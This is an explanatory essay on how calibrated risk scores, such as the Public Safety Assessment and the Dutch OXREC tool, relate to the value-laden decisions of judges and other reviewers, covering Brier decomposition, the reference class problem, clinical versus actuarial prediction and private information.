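# Presenting calibrated predictions to people who must make value-laden decisions

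## Calibrated predictions and the people who decide with them

A calibrated prediction is a probability that matches how often the event happens over many cases. If a weather service forecasts a 60% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about sixty of them, its 60% forecasts are calibrated. Meteorologists worked out much of the theory, and software now produces similar probabilities about people, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate or that a defendant will miss a court date.

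In many of these settings, the software gives a number to a reviewer, the person responsible for the decision. Judges see such numbers when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and doctors see them when choosing a test or allotting an intensive care bed. Child-protection workers receive them alongside reports of neglect, benefits officers alongside claims that may contain errors, and loan officers alongside credit applications. These decisions are value-laden because a mistake in either direction harms somebody, and no amount of data can settle how much one harm should weigh against the other.

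In an invented example, a county's release tool gives a person awaiting trial a score of 20%. Of 1,000 past cases with that score, 200 led to a new arrest before trial and 800 did not. A judge has to decide what to do about this person.

### Score, recommendation, decision

The score is the model's output for one case, given as a probability, a number on a scale or a band such as "moderate risk". The model computes it from features, which are recorded facts about the case, such as age or earlier convictions. A score of 20% means that new arrests followed in about 20% of similar records, and that frequency alone doesn't determine what a judge ought to do.

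A recommendation is a suggested action, such as "release with a monthly check-in". To turn the score into a recommendation, somebody has to add a view about how bad a new arrest is and how bad it is to restrict a person who would not have been arrested again anyway. That view often takes the form of a threshold, a probability above which a policy favours intervening. The decision is what the judge then orders, and it is an override if it differs from the recommendation.

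People who write about these systems often conflate the three. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, complain that fairness researchers speak of a "fair prediction" as if each prediction led to one fixed decision. They give the example of lending, where the right decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's strategy as well as the probability of repayment, so two banks with the same prediction can reasonably make different decisions. They want the people who build the model to be responsible for a meaningful, robust prediction and the information that goes with it, and the people who decide to be responsible for the consequences. The division is a little less clean than that, because whoever built the county's tool chose to predict arrests rather than convictions, and that choice already involves a judgment about what matters.

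Still, the division explains the appeal of giving decision-makers a calibrated probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people who weigh errors differently can each use the same calibrated number for their own decision problem. A strict judge and a lenient one, for example, can both start from 20%. Hullman and colleagues add the condition that the decision rests on the prediction alone, which a judge who has read the file will rarely meet.

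### What calibration requires

A tool is calibrated if, among all cases to which it assigns probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as

E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every value v that the tool produces,

where x stands for the features of a case and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The condition concerns a tool and a population of cases. It cannot hold or fail for a single prediction: the person with the 20% score will have a new arrest or not, and neither result shows that 20% was the wrong number.

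The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram. Each point represents a group of past cases with similar scores, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of bad outcomes on the vertical. For a calibrated tool, the points lie on the diagonal rising from the bottom left corner. The county's 1,000 cases give a point at 20% across and 20% up. A point below the diagonal means the outcome was rarer than predicted, and a point above it means the outcome was more common. Some scatter is due to chance. If the true rate is 20%, the observed share in 1,000 cases will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%, but in 50 cases it can be off by 11.

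A tool can pass this test without looking at any features by giving everyone the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Suppose the base rate in this county is also 20%. A tool that gave every person 20% would be perfectly calibrated, and its reliability diagram would be a single point on the diagonal. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives this example under the title "Calibration is not accuracy" and compares it with the best probability that anyone could compute from the available observations, which is also calibrated. The constant tool lacks resolution, which is how far a tool's predictions separate cases with high outcome rates from cases with low ones.

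### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, combines both properties in one number. It is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A prediction of 20% scores 0.04 when the outcome does not occur and 0.64 when it does. Forecasters get their lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

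In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The derivation takes two steps. First, if a group of cases all received the probability p and the outcome occurred in a share o of them, the average squared error in the group is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). The first term is the penalty for p differing from o, and the second is the error that would remain if p equalled o. Second, if b is the base rate, the average of o(1 − o) across all cases is b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². So reliability is the average of (p − o)², resolution is the average of (o − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends on the population and not on the tool. The name "reliability" misleads many readers because the term measures error, so its best value is zero.

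Four tools, all at a base rate of 20%, show how the terms trade off.

| Tool | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5% for one half, 35% for the other, both correct | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| The same halves, but labelled 15% and 60% | 0.0363 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1738 |
| 0% or 100%, always right | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

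Calibration alone does not make a score useful. The constant tool and the tool that splits cases at 5% and 35% are equally well calibrated, but only the second gives a judge a reason to treat one person differently from another. The whole improvement in Brier score, from 0.16 to 0.1375, comes from resolution. The prediction for each half of the cases is 15 percentage points from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.15², or 0.0225.

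The mislabelled tool sorts people exactly as well as the 5% and 35% tool, yet it has a worse Brier score than the constant tool, which has no information. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general rule that a useful forecast has more resolution than reliability error, so its Brier score is below the uncertainty term. Someone with past outcomes can make the mislabelled tool as good as the calibrated one by relabelling 15% as 5% and 60% as 35%. Relabelling cannot help the constant tool, because it gives everyone the same prediction. Resolution does not even depend on predicting in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) includes the extreme case of a classifier that is always wrong, which has the highest possible resolution and a reliability error of 1.

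An experiment on cancer images shows that people's calibration can improve without a clear gain in resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports on 300 novices who judged how likely it was that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time. Its original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate model, and had a reliability error of 0.036. Novices who practised with these probabilities later made better calibrated judgments on their own, with their reliability error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration did not improve among novices who saw recalibrated probabilities or only categories. The cautious group's resolution rose by only 0.010, which could not be distinguished from the changes in the other groups. These novices seem to have learned mostly to be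 less certain, and did not become clearly better than the others at telling the cells apart.

Machine learning papers more often report expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between stated and observed rates. For the mislabelled tool the gaps are 10 and 25 percentage points, so the error is 17.5 points. For the constant tool the error is zero, so it does not capture resolution. The measure is also unstable. Gopalan and Hu imagine two equally common kinds of case, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. A tool that gives 50% to both has an error of zero. If its predictions shift to 49.9% and 50.1% respectively, the error jumps to 49.9 points, although a reviewer would not notice the change. Analysts usually sort predictions into bins to reduce this instability, but in this example the error is then zero with an odd number of bins and nearly 50 points with an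 even number. A single calibration figure in a sales brochure is therefore of little use without the bins used to calculate it and a measure of resolution.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Courts in dozens of American jurisdictions use a real tool of this type, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports the tool. Its nine inputs are age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

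Fixed tables convert these inputs into points, and the points into three outputs. Two are scores from 1 to 6, for failure to appear in court and for new criminal arrest, and the third is a flag, present or absent, for new violent arrest. Anyone can work a case by hand using the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For example, a 30-year-old might have a non-violent charge, another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and nothing else on record. For new arrest, the pending charge adds 3 points and the conviction adds 1, for a total of 4, which converts to a score of 3. For failure to appear, the same two facts add 1 point each, and 2 points also convert to a score of 3. For new violent arrest, they add 2 points in total, so the flag is absent because it requires at least 4.

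To convert a PSA score of 3 into a probability, someone has to look up how often people with that score had a new arrest, and the rate depends on where the data come from. Tuolumne County, California (2024) prints rates on its form from the sites where researchers developed and validated the PSA, until it has local data. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, counted the outcomes of 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. Together, the two sets of figures make a reliability diagram from real data.

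| New-arrest score | Rate at the development sites | Rate in New Mexico | New Mexico cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8.0% | 2,310 |
| 2 | 15% | 12.2% | 2,825 |
| 3 | 22% | 20.3% | 2,158 |
| 4 | 32% | 28.1% | 1,940 |
| 5 | 45% | 34.0% | 867 |
| 6 | 53% | 40.4% | 772 |

The New Mexico rates rise at every step, so the ordering holds. The points run close to the diagonal at low scores but drop well below it at the top. A New Mexico judge who read a 6 as 53% would overstate the rate by about 13 points. The Brier terms follow from the table. The base rate of 19.5% gives an uncertainty of 0.157. Resolution is about 0.010, less than half that of the invented tool with its 5% and 35%, and the borrowed percentages add a reliability error of about 0.003. Even with perfect local labels, the six levels would lower the Brier score from 0.157 to about 0.147, a real but small improvement.

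These rates may be inaccurate. Severson and colleagues had to drop four fifths of their cases, largely because jail records were unreliable. They also describe the sample as people released before trial, but their summary lists only 83.4% as released. If the count includes people who stayed in jail, the true rates among those released would be higher. The ordering also may not hold in another state. *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment* (2023) found that the PSA predicted none of its three outcomes accurately in Vermont, possibly in part because official records there were incomplete, and advised against adopting it.

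Policy comes in at the next stage. The scoring rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own Decision Making Framework. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that this framework adds local circumstances and values to turn the scores into a recommendation. Tuolumne's grid places the 30-year-old with two 3s at Release Level 2, with monthly checks for new criminal charges. Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* shows identical percentages in its margins but places the same person at Level 1. The placements differ because the counties set different boundaries between release levels, not because either made a statistical error.

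Some of these local rules are contested. In the framework from the City of New Orleans

In some courts, a violence flag automatically raises a person's risk level by one. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells courts to drop these automatic increases. It also explains that Arnold Ventures replaced the Decision Making Framework with a Release Conditions Matrix in 2018. The matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release, and it should not recommend detention or money bail. Not all courts have followed, and Severson and colleagues observe that the same scores can still lead to different conditions in different jurisdictions.

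The judge still makes the decision. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge's printout or file showed the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the criminal record behind them and the recommendation. The judge also had the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account, but held no hearing at that stage and heard from neither the defendant nor a lawyer. Judges who received the PSA set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46% of cases.

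<!-- Correction to source labels: the two markers around "Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025)..." and the "Severson and colleagues" that follows the New Mexico table carry the label S19; both should be S9. -->

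## What a rate among similar past cases says about one person

The 20% score is based on 1,000 people, and the person now in front of the judge is not one of them. Long before courts had software, psychologists and doctors were arguing about whether a rate like this applies to the next individual. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the argument through three of them.

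In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to treating the rate in a group as the chance for one member. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which, because "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered critics who said that statisticians have nothing to count because every patient is unique. Hill replied that if this were true, doctors would have nothing to go on either, since they too choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, sometimes in only two or three patients.

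Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, took a position between them in a 1954 book, though closer to Hill's. Meehl agreed that cases are unique and asked for which questions counting works anyway. He limited his claim for counting to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. He required the formula and the expert to work from the same data, and compared how often each was right. He left open-ended questions to clinicians, by which he meant any specialists who reach a judgment informally, which would include a judge reading a file.

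Hill's reply doesn't quite refute Allport, who could accept that doctors generalise and still deny that the result is the patient's own chance. But Allport's alternative requires knowing every cause. A judge can't use the fact that a person is either certain to be arrested or certain not to be without knowing which. The judge can at least use a rate, although more than one rate applies to the same person.

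### Several rates for the same person

Suppose the county's tool ignores jobs and recent moves, and this person has a job and moved to the county two months ago. A clerk goes back to the 1,000 files and counts.

| Past cases with a 20% score | People | New arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Had a job | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Had recently moved to the county | 100 | 30 | 30% |
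| Had a job and had recently moved | 15 | 3 | 20% |

A tool that took jobs into account would give this person 10%, and a tool that took recent moves into account would give 30%. Both would be calibrated, and so is the original. Gopalan and Hu likewise point out that two calibrated forecasts can give 60% and 30% chances of rain for the same day without contradiction, because each is an average over a different set of days.

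Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The reference class is the group of past cases whose outcome rate becomes the probability for the new one, and the data don't determine which group to use. A narrower group can improve predictions, but it also leaves fewer cases for estimating the rate. The 400 people without jobs had 140 new arrests, a rate of 35%, and splitting the cases by employment into 10% and 35% groups lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.145. Also requiring a recent move leaves 15 people, and their three arrests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 45%.

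Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer might want to know the risk that he will die within 12 months. The insurer can match Sam with other people on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and use their death rate. But that rate depends on which facts the insurer picked, and it leaves out other things the insurer knows about Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle at a stable value, which he calls "deep" risk, as the insurer added more facts. Such evidence would also be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks with each added fact until only Sam is in it.

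Treating the probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not help either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a reply to Jonathan Fuller, discusses what a doctor can mean by saying that a patient has a 10% risk of stroke. It argues that the difficulty lies in deciding which objective facts should constrain the doctor's belief, and it cites Alan Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability runs into the reference class problem. The 20% on the judge's screen is therefore shorthand for roughly "20% among people with records like this one, ignoring jobs and recent moves".

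### What outcomes can and cannot refute

Dawid also starts from individual probabilities, wherever they came from, and asks what results in a group would discredit them. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered days, a forecaster who says 50% every day passes the ordinary calibration check but fails it on the odd-numbered days alone. In Dawid's strictest test, the checker can pick any subset of cases using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test over an endless run of cases, their probabilities must converge. Outcomes can therefore constrain individual probabilities far more than they do under the ordinary calibration check.

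This result is weaker than it looks for anyone deciding about one person, because it holds only relative to the information in use. The county's tool, which uses criminal records, and a better-informed tool, which uses records and jobs, can both pass the test while giving this person 20% and 10% respectively. The second tool's probabilities only have to average 20% across the whole group, as 10% and 35% do here. Because the result concerns the long run, someone could also change the numbers for any finite set of people and the tool would still pass.

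Dawid imagines a prisoner called Cain who is up for parole. He suggests stating the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Other people can check his forecasts over many prisoners. He declines to be judged on how close his forecasts come to the "objective" individual risks, partly because "there are no such things!"

In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues turn this kind of testing into an audit. An auditor receives past case files with outcomes that are either real or simulated by drawing an outcome for each person from the tool's probability. If the auditor can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones, the record does not refute the tool.

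An auditor in the county who sees only scores and outcomes could not tell the real files from the simulated ones, because both contain about 200 arrests per 1,000 people. If the files also record whether each person has a job, the auditor can easily identify the real ones. In the real files, arrests are three and a half times as common among people without jobs, while in the simulated files having a job makes no difference.

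Dwork and colleagues compare different levels of auditor access, using the example of a medical board that checks a program for predicting five-year survival. If the board can see the patients' files, their outcomes and the program's predictions, it can in effect require multicalibration, which is calibration both overall and within each of a chosen list of subgroups. If it can also run the program on new patients or read its code, it can set harder tests. Under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, a program must be much more complex to pass those tests. Dwork and colleagues treat this as a scientific reason for courts to let auditors query a risk tool directly, rather than only inspect its past predictions.

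No audit of this kind can test Allport's claim. Of the 1,000 people, 200 may have been certain to be arrested and the other 800 certain not to be, or each person may have had a 20% chance. If nothing in the files separates the 200 from the 800, no record of outcomes could favour one account over the other.

### Formulas against experts

Meehl's narrower question, whether a formula or an expert predicts better, has an empirical answer. The earliest comparison he found concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 facts, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the scores with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists.

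| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tally, with ten points as the dividing line | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The tally did only modestly better than the two psychiatrists. It was clearly better than one at predicting violations and clearly better than the other at predicting successes, and otherwise did about as well as they did. But it produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

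Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the study differently. They say there were three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also put the sample at 3,000 men. Burgess had 1,000 cases from each of three prisons, and the total of 1,000 that Recht repeats comes from a slip in Meehl's book.

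Other early studies had wider margins. Grove and Meehl reproduce results from 1941 on electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, which compared a 30-item scale with a hospital's psychiatrists at predicting how much each of 343 patients would improve. Across the five outcome categories, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Many items on the scale were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, such as a rating of the patient's character, so people still had to make the observations. The scale's advantage therefore came at least partly from how it combined them.

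*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. In Grove and Meehl's count of the same studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician. They treated a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct, although Recht gives the threshold as about five points. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field or profession in common, and experience made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. Recht also summarises a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured clinicians.

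In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the data the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than they did. A 1943 study shows how little the extra data could help. College counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview, while an equation used only an aptitude score and high school grades. The equation did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

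Roughly half of all comparisons were nearly tied, so the evidence for "seldom worse and often better" is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of advantage.

### Why averaging favours the group rate

Recht thinks the formulas' success follows almost by definition from how people score the contest. The argument needs only a little algebra. Take N people, with features x, outcomes y and predictions p as before. A scoring function S(p, y) gives the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, and the contest goes to whoever has the lowest average:

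average score = (1/N) Σᵢ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

A forecaster who sees only the features has to give the same prediction to everyone whose features are identical. So the sum can be sorted into groups. If nₓ people have features x, and the outcome occurred for a share qₓ of them, then

average score = Σₓ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

Each bracket contains only its own group's prediction, so the forecaster can minimise each one separately. The best prediction for a group depends only on the scoring function and qₓ, the group's outcome rate.

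Under the Brier score, the bracket is the group's average squared error, which is lowest when pₓ = qₓ. For the county's 1,000 people, predicting 30% instead of 20% would raise the average from 0.16 to 0.17. The group rate is the best prediction only under what statisticians call proper scoring rules, which include the Brier score. If the score instead counts wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, the best strategy is to say "no new arrest" for all 1,000 people and be right about 800. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, the best prediction is 0% for everyone, even though 200 of them were arrested. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general pattern in which the choice of metric fixes the best behaviour in advance.

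The algebra proves less than "almost by definition" suggests. It sets a limit on how well anyone can predict from a given set of features, but nobody knows qₓ until the outcomes are in. An expert with good instincts could come close to that limit, and a formula built from sparse or old data could fall well short of it. The derivation also doesn't predict a gap as wide as 81% to 45%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had additional evidence, so they could have exceeded the limit for the formula's features. They usually didn't, and that is a finding about clinicians that doesn't follow from the scoring.

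The ceiling also depends on how finely the features divide people. If the data are so detailed that everyone is a group of one, qₓ is 0 or 1 for each person and the best prediction in hindsight is perfect. This is Allport's certainty again, and it is no use beforehand. Dwork and colleagues point out that tools using genomes or browsing histories often have data this detailed. These tools have no identical past cases to count, so they have to rely on a model of which differences matter.

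Recht is more convincing about what averaging does to arguments over a single case. Meehl considered the clinician who objects that "this one is different". He proposed counting how often clinicians had been right when they said so, and ignoring them if they had done worse than the actuarial table. He accepted that a clinician may notice something decisive that the table lacks, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. But he insisted that "always the actuary will have the final word", because those exceptions must be tallied too.

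Suppose the judge marks 100 of the 1,000 people as riskier than their score. If about 20 of them are arrested, the judge's sense that they were riskier added nothing. If 50 are, the judge knows something that isn't in the tool's data, and the county should try to record it.

Meehl's answer is hard to fault in principle, but the tally takes a long time to build. Among 20 exceptions, we would expect about four arrests if the judge had no special insight, and about eight if the judge had picked out people with a true rate of 40%. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Recht's own objection is that judges and doctors weigh benefits that the tally leaves out, and that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. Whether it is fair to act on a group's rate at all is a separate question.

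### When the past stops resembling the present

Even the best possible table relies on the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Statisticians call one version of this assumption exchangeability, which Hullman and colleagues define as the condition that reordering the old and new cases would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The assumption can fail even if no one changes the tool.

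Suppose the county's economy improves, and 800 of the next 1,000 people with a 20% score have jobs instead of 600. If the rates for people with and without jobs stay at 10% and 35%, there will be 150 new arrests, so the correct figure for the group is 15%. Changes in police practice can also make scores outdated. If the police stop making arrests for minor drug possession, the same people will have fewer new arrests, but their scores won't change. Recht notes that technology companies call this loss of accuracy staleness and constantly retrain their systems to counter it, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades.

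Dutch probation services adopted the OXREC tool in 2018 to estimate the chance that a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years. They use it about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2025), found problems both with how the tool was transferred between countries and with its software.

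OXREC's weights come from data on people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation officers apply them to suspects and to people who never went to prison, and the Dutch version defines 11 of the 13 inputs differently. For instance, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in the Swedish data, but the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after one's children. When the developers tested the tool on Dutch cases, its estimates were too high, so they applied the same downward adjustment to everyone's estimate.

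Relabelling of that kind keeps people in the same order, so it can't restore lost resolution. A standard measure of ordering is the probability that someone who reoffended had a higher score than someone who did not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The probation services could have re-estimated the weights from the cases they collected after 2018, but never did.

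The software faults were ordinary programming mistakes, unrelated to ageing data. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. To estimate the damage, the Inspectorate simulated possible combinations of inputs with and without the faults. For reoffending in general, the faults put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, and two thirds of those were rated too low.

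This figure combines the effects of the software errors and some of the methodological problems, and it comes from simulated people rather than case files. It compares the installed tool with the tool its developers intended, not with the rate at which Dutch offenders went on to commit crimes, so it doesn't show how well either version is calibrated today.

Seena Fazel, one of OXREC's developers, told NL Times that the errors lay in local software that the developers had no part in. Fazel also said that they had revised the model for Dutch use, and that predicted risk differed by about 1 percent on average in a simulation of 100,000 people. The Inspectorate found average errors of 4.9 points where the tool underestimated general reoffending and 6.2 points where it overestimated it. The figures may differ partly because the simulation's average let errors in opposite directions cancel. Underestimates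 made up 75% of the Inspectorate's cases, so cancelling would reduce its figures to a net underestimate of about 2 points. A small average can therefore coexist with large errors for individuals, some of which exceeded 15 points.

Probation staff had little chance of noticing that OXREC had been installed wrongly. The Inspectorate found that they had not learned enough about how it works to judge when its output was less reliable, and they heard in an internal podcast that their own judgment without it was no better than tossing a coin. Studies in which working formulas beat clinicians do not support deferring to a wrongly installed one.

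## Evidence the model has not seen

Meehl's broken-leg example is the classic case for departing from a formula. If a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, no sensible person would keep that estimate after learning that the filmgoer broke a leg this morning. The formula may work well for filmgoers in general, but broken legs are so rare that its data contain few or none.

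Meehl also warned that most exceptions are weaker than the broken leg. A broken leg is easy to verify and keeps nearly everybody at home, regardless of their age or taste in films. A clinician's feeling that a patient is unusually determined to recover is hard to verify and much more loosely connected to the outcome. A judge's knowledge about the person with the 20% score usually falls between these two. For example, a relative may have offered the person a room, or the arresting officer's account may describe a quarrel that is likely to flare up again. Evidence that the reviewer has and the model lacks is called private information.

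### Calibration with and without private information

Hullman and colleagues write x for the features and w for the private information. The county's tool is calibrated only on x. The judge also knows w and needs P(y = 1 | x, w), the rate among people who share both the record and the private facts. Calibration on x guarantees only that the rates for these narrower groups average to 20%.

The county's tool, for example, ignores whether a person has a job, and the rate of new arrests was only 10% among people who had one. A judge who knows that this person has a job but still relies on the tool's 20% overestimates the risk by ten percentage points, even though the tool has no calibration error. If the judge favours intervening above 15%, that overestimate reverses the decision. In Hullman and colleagues' worst case, the reviewer's private information reveals the outcome completely and the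 model's features carry no information about it, so a reviewer who follows the score ignores all the useful evidence.

A reviewer with no private information has nothing to add to a calibrated probability, so automation should give the best decisions. Hullman and colleagues observe that people who recommend showing a model's uncertainty, so that users trust it to the right degree, tend to assume without saying so that users have no private information. Organisations often can't tell whether their experts know something useful that the model lacks, because until very recently hardly anyone had developed methods for detecting this.

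### Updating by odds, and counting evidence twice

The arithmetic for adding private information to a score is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | new arrest) / P(evidence | no new arrest)

In the county's files, 60 of the 200 people who had a new arrest had a job (30%), as did 540 of the 800 who had no new arrest (67.5%). The likelihood ratio for having a job is therefore 30/67.5, or about 0.44. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 (200/800) by 0.44 gives odds of 0.11, or a probability of 10%. This matches the direct count, in which 60 of the 600 people with jobs had a new arrest.

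Suppose the judge has a letter from an employer who has known the person for three years and vouches for them. In the judge's experience, people who stay out of trouble are four times as likely to have such a letter as people who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by this ratio gives new odds of 0.0625, and the probability falls from 20% to about 6%.

That calculation is probably wrong, because the judge's experience covers all defendants, not just those with a 20% score. People with good letters also tend to have few convictions and no missed court dates, and the tool has already lowered their scores for those reasons. The judge needs the likelihood ratio among people with the same record, or at least the same score. Suppose a clerk goes through the 1,000 files and finds letters for 320 of the 800 people without a new arrest (40%) and 64 of the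 200 with one (32%). The ratio is 32/40, or 0.8, so the odds fall only to 0.2 and the probability to about 17%.

The judge who arrives at 6% has counted most of the evidence twice, first through the score and then through the letter. With a threshold of 10%, this mistake would change the decision. A judge who sees a high score and raises the estimate further because of a pending charge also counts the same evidence twice, since the charge helped to produce the score. Letters can overlap too. If two people write about the same job, the second letter adds little, and multiplying by both ratios overstates the evidence.

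Reviewers therefore have to know what the score already includes. They can start with a list of the tool's features. The features on it don't justify further adjustment unless there is reason to think the tool weighs them badly. But a fact that isn't on the list may still add little new information. The county tool's features don't include employment letters, for example, but they capture most of what the letters reveal. Reviewers can learn how much the letters add only from a count of outcomes among people with similar scores, with and without letters, and few reviewers have been given one.

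### When the score and the reviewer's own confidence conflict

Most private information is never recorded in a form that a clerk could count. A judge could instead record a single overall impression of the person, such as low or high concern, before seeing the score. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that a reviewer who combines such an impression with a score can fail to make the best decisions, even if the score is perfectly calibrated and the impression is informative.

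An invented set of 2,000 past cases shows how. Half had a score of 20% and half a score of 40%.

| Score | Judge's concern | People | New arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 20% | High | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| 40% | Low | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 40% | High | 800 | 280 | 35% |

Both scores are calibrated, with 200 and 400 new arrests per 1,000 people. The judge's concern is also informative, since the overall rate of new arrests is 22.5% among people the judge has low concern about and 35% among those the judge has high concern about. But the judge worries mostly about serious charges, and the people with the most new arrests are those with long records and petty charges, such as habitual shoplifters. They get a high score but cause the judge little concern.

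If the judge considers a needless intervention exactly as bad as a missed arrest, the threshold for intervening is 50%. The best rule is then to intervene only for the 200 people with a 40% score and low concern. On these past outcomes, it makes 560 mistakes: 80 needless interventions and 480 missed arrests. No sensible judge would find this rule, because it is stricter with people who seem less worrying. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a reviewer rational if a higher score or greater concern never leads to a more lenient decision. A rational judge who intervened for those 200 people would also have to intervene for the 800 with the same score and high concern, and would make 800 mistakes. A rational judge does best by leaving everyone alone, which results in 600 mistakes.

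What the table lacks is human-alignment. Writing v for the score and h for the reviewer's own confidence that the outcome will occur, a score is perfectly aligned if

P(y = 1 | v, h) ≤ P(y = 1 | v′, h′) whenever v ≤ v′ and h ≤ h′.

The outcome must never become less frequent when the score rises, the reviewer's confidence rises, or both do. The table violates this condition by 25 percentage points, because the outcome's frequency drops from 60% to 35% at a score of 40%. If violations exceed a small amount α in only a small share of cases, then some rational rule comes within a fixed multiple of α of the best possible result. The multiple depends on the stakes of each kind of mistake.

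One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score within each level of the reviewer's confidence, so that P(y = 1 | v, h) = v for every v and h. Alignment only requires the risks to be in the right order, while multicalibration also makes the numbers correct. The county could achieve multicalibration by first asking for the judge's level of concern and then displaying the rate from the matching row of the table. The judge would see 10% or 60% for people of low concern, and always 35% for people of high concern. Applying a 50% threshold to the displayed number then gives the best rule.

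The method needs enough past cases to estimate a rate for every combination of score and concern, and "high concern" may mean different things to different judges. The displayed number also now includes the judge's impression, so a judge who adjusts it for that impression counts the same evidence twice.

### A card game with 703 people

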